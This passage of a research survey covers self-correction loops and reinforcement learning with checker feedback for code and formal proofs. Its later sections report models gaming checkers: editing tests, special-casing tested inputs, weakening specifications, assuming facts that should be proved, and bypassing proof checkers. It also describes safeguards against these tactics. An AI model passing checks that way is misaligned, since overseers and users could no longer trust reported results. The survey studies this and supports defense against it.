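The rule needs some adjustment for a Reflexion agent, because its notes are meant to describe earlier attempts. The old reports in this experiment did harm, but they were presented as reports on the current program. A note clearly marked as a lesson from a previous attempt may be safer, but the experiment didn't test that.

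### Keeping the last accepted version

A loop can't always stop when the checker accepts its output. A program may pass its tests but still need to run faster, or a formal text may satisfy the solver but fail a later check of its meaning. The equivalence-proof loop described earlier kept revising proofs that had already passed, and lost 70 of them as a result. When a loop has to continue, it can store the last accepted version and replace it only with another that passes.

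*BiVerify* (2026), a self-correction method for mathematics problems, suggests how many correct answers storing accepted versions could save. It turned 288 wrong answers into correct ones at some point, but 27 of those were wrong again at the end. It also broke 22 answers that had been correct from the start. Storing accepted versions would have protected these answers only with a way to identify them as correct, which a checker provides.

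Gao and colleagues tested a guarded loop that combined these rules. It used only reports on the current program, accepted a revision only if it passed the extra tests, and otherwise restored the previous version. The 7B model had three rounds, and each count below is out of 135.

| Starting program | Correct at the end, ordinary loop | Correct at the end, guarded loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 122 | 135 |
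| Wrong | 100 | 93 |

The guarded loop broke nothing but repaired seven fewer programs than the ordinary loop. By these counts, it would leave more programs correct if at least 36% were correct at the start. This estimate is rough because all 13 of the ordinary loop's failures came from three tasks, and the difference could be due to chance. The guarded loop also marked fewer correct programs as finished, 211 compared with 219, and missed the researchers' preset target for finished work.

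The guard may have lost repairs because it threw away every revision that failed, including those that had fixed part of the problem. A loop could avoid this by letting the model work on a rejected draft while storing the accepted version separately. Gao and colleagues didn't test that design. They also tried similar guards on 24 bugs in real software projects, but in the main comparisons the agents finished only 27 of 1,152 runs, too few to show whether the guards helped. With one model, the guarded loop accepted six wrong repairs because its tests missed them.

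### Allowing the model to change nothing

A loop that requires a new version every round encourages unnecessary edits. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. The correct response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The study counted any change to working code as a failure, whether or not it broke anything.

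The instructions made a large difference. The table also includes a second test, on 150 bugs that an earlier repair had failed to fix, so leaving the code alone was a mistake.

| Instruction | Bug already fixed: Sonnet 4.6 left code alone | Bug already fixed: GPT-5.4 mini left code alone | Bug still present: Sonnet 4.6 left code alone | Bug still present: GPT-5.4 mini left code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
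| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help unless the instruction also presented "no change" as an acceptable result. But adding that option made them more likely to leave a real bug in place. More thinking time had little effect on GPT-5.4 mini, which left fixed code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest setting and 65.8% at the highest.

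The agents had to decide for themselves whether the bug was still there. A checker can settle that question when its specification covers the bug. But program verifiers sometimes reject correct programs, so a rejection shouldn't force the model to rewrite its program. The model needs to be able to keep the program and repair the proof, or report that it can't resolve the rejection.

The loop also needs a way to register the model's decision to leave a program unchanged. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model was counted as breaking five correct programs when it had current test reports. In all five cases it replied only that it was done, and because the reply contained no code, the loop recorded an invalid program in place of the correct one. Gao and colleagues propose separate actions for keeping the program, replacing it, and handing the problem to someone else. Under that scheme,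 the loop would have treated those five replies as decisions to keep the program.

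## Does training on checker feedback teach repair or only how to pass?

Most models in the repair experiments above had only prompt instructions for using feedback. Training might change the results, because a model that has practised with error messages may stop copying its failed attempts. It also risks teaching the model to pass without doing the task, because when the checker's verdict is the reward, training reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

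The usual way to train a model to correct its answers is multi-turn reinforcement learning. The model answers a problem, receives feedback or an instruction to revise, and answers again. A program scores the later answer, and training makes high-scoring sequences of responses more likely. A simpler method is to train the model to imitate successful corrections.

### Why ready-made corrections teach little

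*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) clearly shows the weakness of imitation. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered MATH problems and then revised each answer once, without being told whether it was right. In the table, "fixed" and "broken" are shares of all problems.

| Training | Right at first | Right after revision | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
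| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus correct answers that stayed correct | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of correct answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

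Training on successful corrections alone made revision slightly worse, probably because changing the answer was the right choice in every example. Adding examples of correct answers that stayed correct produced models that seldom broke correct answers but also seldom fixed wrong ones. Many of their revisions were identical to the first answer.

The examples also contained mistakes from an earlier version of the model. Training on paired answers made the model better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. In programming, paired training likewise raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

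Reinforcement learning trains the model on its current answers, so it learns from mistakes it still makes. But this doesn't necessarily teach it to revise. On the training problems, a model gets the same reward for answering correctly at first and repeating the answer as for correcting a mistake. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the difference between them did not grow.

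Their method, SCoRe, therefore begins by rewarding the second answer while keeping the first close to what the untrained model would write, so the model can increase its reward only by revising. SCoRe then rewards both answers and adds α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the reward for the second, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The added term is α when the model fixes a wrong answer and −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

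On MATH, SCoRe turned an 11.2-point loss from revision into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer correct answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers left to fix. The model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. On HumanEval it learned more about repair, as the share of programs it fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

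Kumar and colleagues compared revision with fresh attempts, using 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. The two methods used the same number of solutions, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. The model had only an answer key during training and no checker at test time.

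### Learning to use test results

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added a checker's feedback to training. Meta's Llama 3.1 models had up to three attempts to write a program for each competition problem. After a failed attempt, the model received the results of a few public tests. The reward depended on a larger set of private tests, which the model never saw. The table gives the share of problems solved by each method's single final program.

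| Model | Three fresh attempts | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion, trained with RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion, untrained | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion, trained with RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, repair with feedback scored almost the same as fresh attempts, as in the comparisons above. After training, repair scored higher than fresh attempts by 6.3 points for the smaller model and 9.8 for the larger. The larger model also did better than a version that Gehring and colleagues trained to solve problems in one attempt, which scored 27.3% with three fresh attempts. Imitating successful repair dialogues again failed to help, as fine-tuning the larger model on them left its score at 27.2%.

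In a placebo test, the feedback consisted of test results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired their programs less reliably, so they were using the content of the feedback. But their chance of solving a problem at least once in ten runs fell only slightly. They had also learned to try something different after a failure, whereas the untrained models often resubmitted the same program.

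The advantage shrank with more attempts. With 100 samples and ten submissions per problem, training raised the larger model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model's programs less varied. They matched the number of attempts, not the number of tokens.

### Provers trained on Lean's messages

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model for Lean, learned to repair proofs through both imitation and reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement stage, half of the problems required a new proof and half required a correction to a failed one (Lin, Tang et al., 2025). With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter model proved 88.1% of miniF2F without revision and 90.4% with it. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, revision raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

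Revision had a larger budget in these comparisons, because each of the 32 attempts could include two corrections, for up to 96 proofs. The model reached 90.5% on miniF2F with 128 fresh attempts, so revision gains little when the budget is counted in proofs. Revision does better when the budget is counted in tokens. An attempt with its revisions could use up to 40,000 tokens and a fresh attempt up to 30,000, so 32 revised attempts had the same token limit as about 43 fresh ones, and even 64 fresh attempts scored only 89.8%.

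A longer version of the loop, with up to five revisions and a limit of 128,000 tokens, provides stronger evidence. It reached 92.7% with 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 fresh attempts. Removing the compiler's messages lowered the score significantly, so the gain did not come only from more attempts.

Li, Tian and Wang (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Compile to Compress*. They trained Goedel-Prover-V2 further on failed proofs, each paired with a correct proof and an explanation of the repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first explanations. Goedel-Prover-V2 then attempted new problems, and its successful repairs became further training data. The prompt contained only the latest failed proof and its errors, so it didn't grow from round to round.

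At each step, a search program either requested a fresh attempt or chose an earlier failure to repair. One version chose among these options at random. With 256 attempts, this gives only about six fresh attempts on average, so nearly all are repairs. The other version used a trained model to estimate which option was most promising. The table gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved, out of 660.

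| Model and method | 64 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fresh attempts | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Trained further on complete proofs, fresh attempts | 28 | 37 | 44 |
| Trained on repairs, random choice | 63 | 80 | 104 |
| Trained on repairs, learned choice | 63 | 82 | 110 |

With 256 attempts, the original model processed about 979 million tokens over the whole benchmark, and the repair model with random choice processed a similar number, about 986 million. The repair model read far more input but generated half as much output, and generating a token takes more compute than reading one. This is strong evidence that a trained repair loop can beat fresh attempts when both process about the same number of tokens, although the PutnamBench test doesn't separate the effect of better repair from that of any improvement in the model's first attempts.

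Li and colleagues also compared search methods on miniF2F using the same trained model. On 26 problems of medium difficulty, fresh attempts solved 20 and continuous repair solved 16. On the 38 hardest, fresh attempts solved four, continuous repair five, random choice seven and learned choice ten. These numbers are small, but they fit the earlier formula for independent attempts. By that formula, replacing a fresh attempt with a repair helps only if the repair is more likely to succeed, so repair is most likely to help on problems where fresh attempts almost never succeed.

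The position of an error message mattered too. An earlier prover had one attempt and one repair on each of 477 problems. After two rounds of training, it solved 284 when each message appeared beside the line it referred to, but only 246 when all the messages came at the end. The untrained model solved 277 with two fresh attempts and no repair.

Even after training, the repair model fixed errors of form more often than errors of reasoning. On the hard problems, it fixed 1.38% of unknown-name errors and 4.04% of errors in which Lean could not infer something the proof left implicit. It fixed only 0.07% of failures by `linarith`, a command that tries to derive a contradiction from linear inequalities, although these made up a quarter of the errors in its training data. Such a failure often means the step needs a different argument.

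### Filtered programs and written reflections

Other training methods use a checker without teaching the model to repair. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a model translated logic puzzles into answer-set programs one clue at a time. A translation became a training example if the solver clingo found that the puzzle's known solution was still among the program's answers. Training on these examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on one set of puzzles from 31.1% to 55.4%.

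This filter catches translated clues that are too strict but not ones that are too weak, because a rule that excludes nothing always keeps the known solution. The method partly compensates on new puzzles by having the model write five translations of each clue, from which a program prefers those that leave fewer answers. This raised the score to 66.8%. The ranking relies on knowing that the puzzle has a single solution, and a wrong rule that leaves one wrong answer ranks highest. Schrader and colleagues did not compare repair with fresh attempts, and their loop mostly works by sampling new translations.

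*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training a model to write Reflexion notes. During training on maths problems, the model reads one of its wrong solutions, writes an analysis of the mistake, and solves the problem again. If the new answer is right, training reinforces only the analysis. The feedback comes from an answer key, with no diagnostic from a checker.

ScRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks to 64.8%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 77.8% and 76.4%. Success at correcting earlier failures rose from 8.4% to 19.0% for the smaller model and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the larger. But a fresh attempt would probably have worked more often than reflection, because the failures came from problems that the model had answered correctly in a third to two-thirds of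 its samples.

### Using diagnostics as the reward

A pass/fail verdict is a poor reward when nearly every attempt fails, because all the failures score the same. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded partial progress instead. Their models wrote programs and proofs for fixed specifications over as many as 20 turns, with access to the checker throughout. The checker divides each task into facts to prove, such as an index staying within a list's bounds. The reward depends on the weighted share of facts proved, with a large bonus for complete success.

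On new Dafny tasks, this training raised the share of programs that passed the checker from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a reward based only on the verdict, with all other settings the same, raised it to 71.0%. Imitating reference proofs lowered it to 53.2%. Diagnostics can therefore help in training even where they add little to a prompt. But these comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show whether the trained model should repair a program or start again.

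### Passing without doing the task

A program can pass its checker in several ways without doing what was requested. In the earlier example, the task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a list. If the model can edit the specification, it can drop the "leftmost" requirement from the postcondition. If it can add assumptions, it can assume what it was supposed to prove. If it can see the tests, it can write a program that is right only for the tested lists. The checker accepts the program in each case, and training on that verdict makes the behaviour more common.

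During ordinary repair, models sometimes stumble on ways to pass the checker without fixing the error, as when one weakened a colouring rule to clear a contradiction. Training can make these shortcuts systematic. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs, and the share that passed the checker rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited specifications too weak to require the intended program. After Tan removed weak and vulnerable tasks, multi-turn training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and methods, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how often the models exploited weak specifications.

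A proof can depend mostly on an assumption, even a true one, as the equivalence proofs showed. The danger is greater when the checker accepts the assumption without proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests models on writing verified programs, reports attempts to bypass the proof checker in this way. Its loop runs a separate script to detect these attempts before it counts a program as correct.

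The best measurements of how often models fit their code to the tests come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that no program could both follow the written instructions and pass. The models were told to put the written task first, so every pass violated their instructions.

One study gave GPT-5 and other models coding tasks that they couldn't pass honestly. On tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected result was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others often wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show that training on tests caused this behaviour.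 Because no task could be passed honestly, the results also give little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

The surrounding loop changed the rates considerably. All the figures below come from tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change to the loop | Model and tasks | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions with feedback | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |
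| Instruction to stop and report bad tests | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Feedback also helped the models solve tasks honestly, raising their average score on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. The option to hand over a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

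A model can also exploit a checker without tampering with anything. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer a general logical rule from labelled examples. Models sometimes met the checker's criteria without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

### Safeguards during training

The simplest protection is to keep the specification outside the model's control. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from every submitted program, compare it with the original, and count any added, removed or altered condition as a failure. Before the attempt begins, they also fix the list of facts to be proved, so that the model can't earn credit for proving trivial statements of its own.

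**A ban on unproved assumptions.** A second check looks for commands that make the checker accept a fact without proof. The scores make cheating less profitable than an honest failure:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete but honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted program with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| A fact assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

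The trained models' high pass rate therefore can't come from altered specifications or from assumptions that the check detects. But the pass rate still measures only what the checker accepts. Tasks that also required a repair to a real software project give better evidence that the training taught useful skills. The share of repairs that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

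**Held-out tests.** RLEF used separate tests for feedback and reward, so a program that merely copied the public answers would have earned no reward. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut the pass rate on impossible tasks almost to zero, which gives some support for this approach. The drop was partly inevitable, because a model can hardly produce an arbitrary wrong result it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but models still wrote code for particular test cases.

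*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker before training begins, which means feeding it many generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts.

A locked specification can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues report that human reviewers found errors in the formalisation of more than 80% of a sample of unsolved problems from one Lean training set. A statement that is false or too strong mostly wastes computation, because the model can't prove it and gets no reward. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because it is easier to prove than the intended one, and the model is rewarded for the wrong answer.
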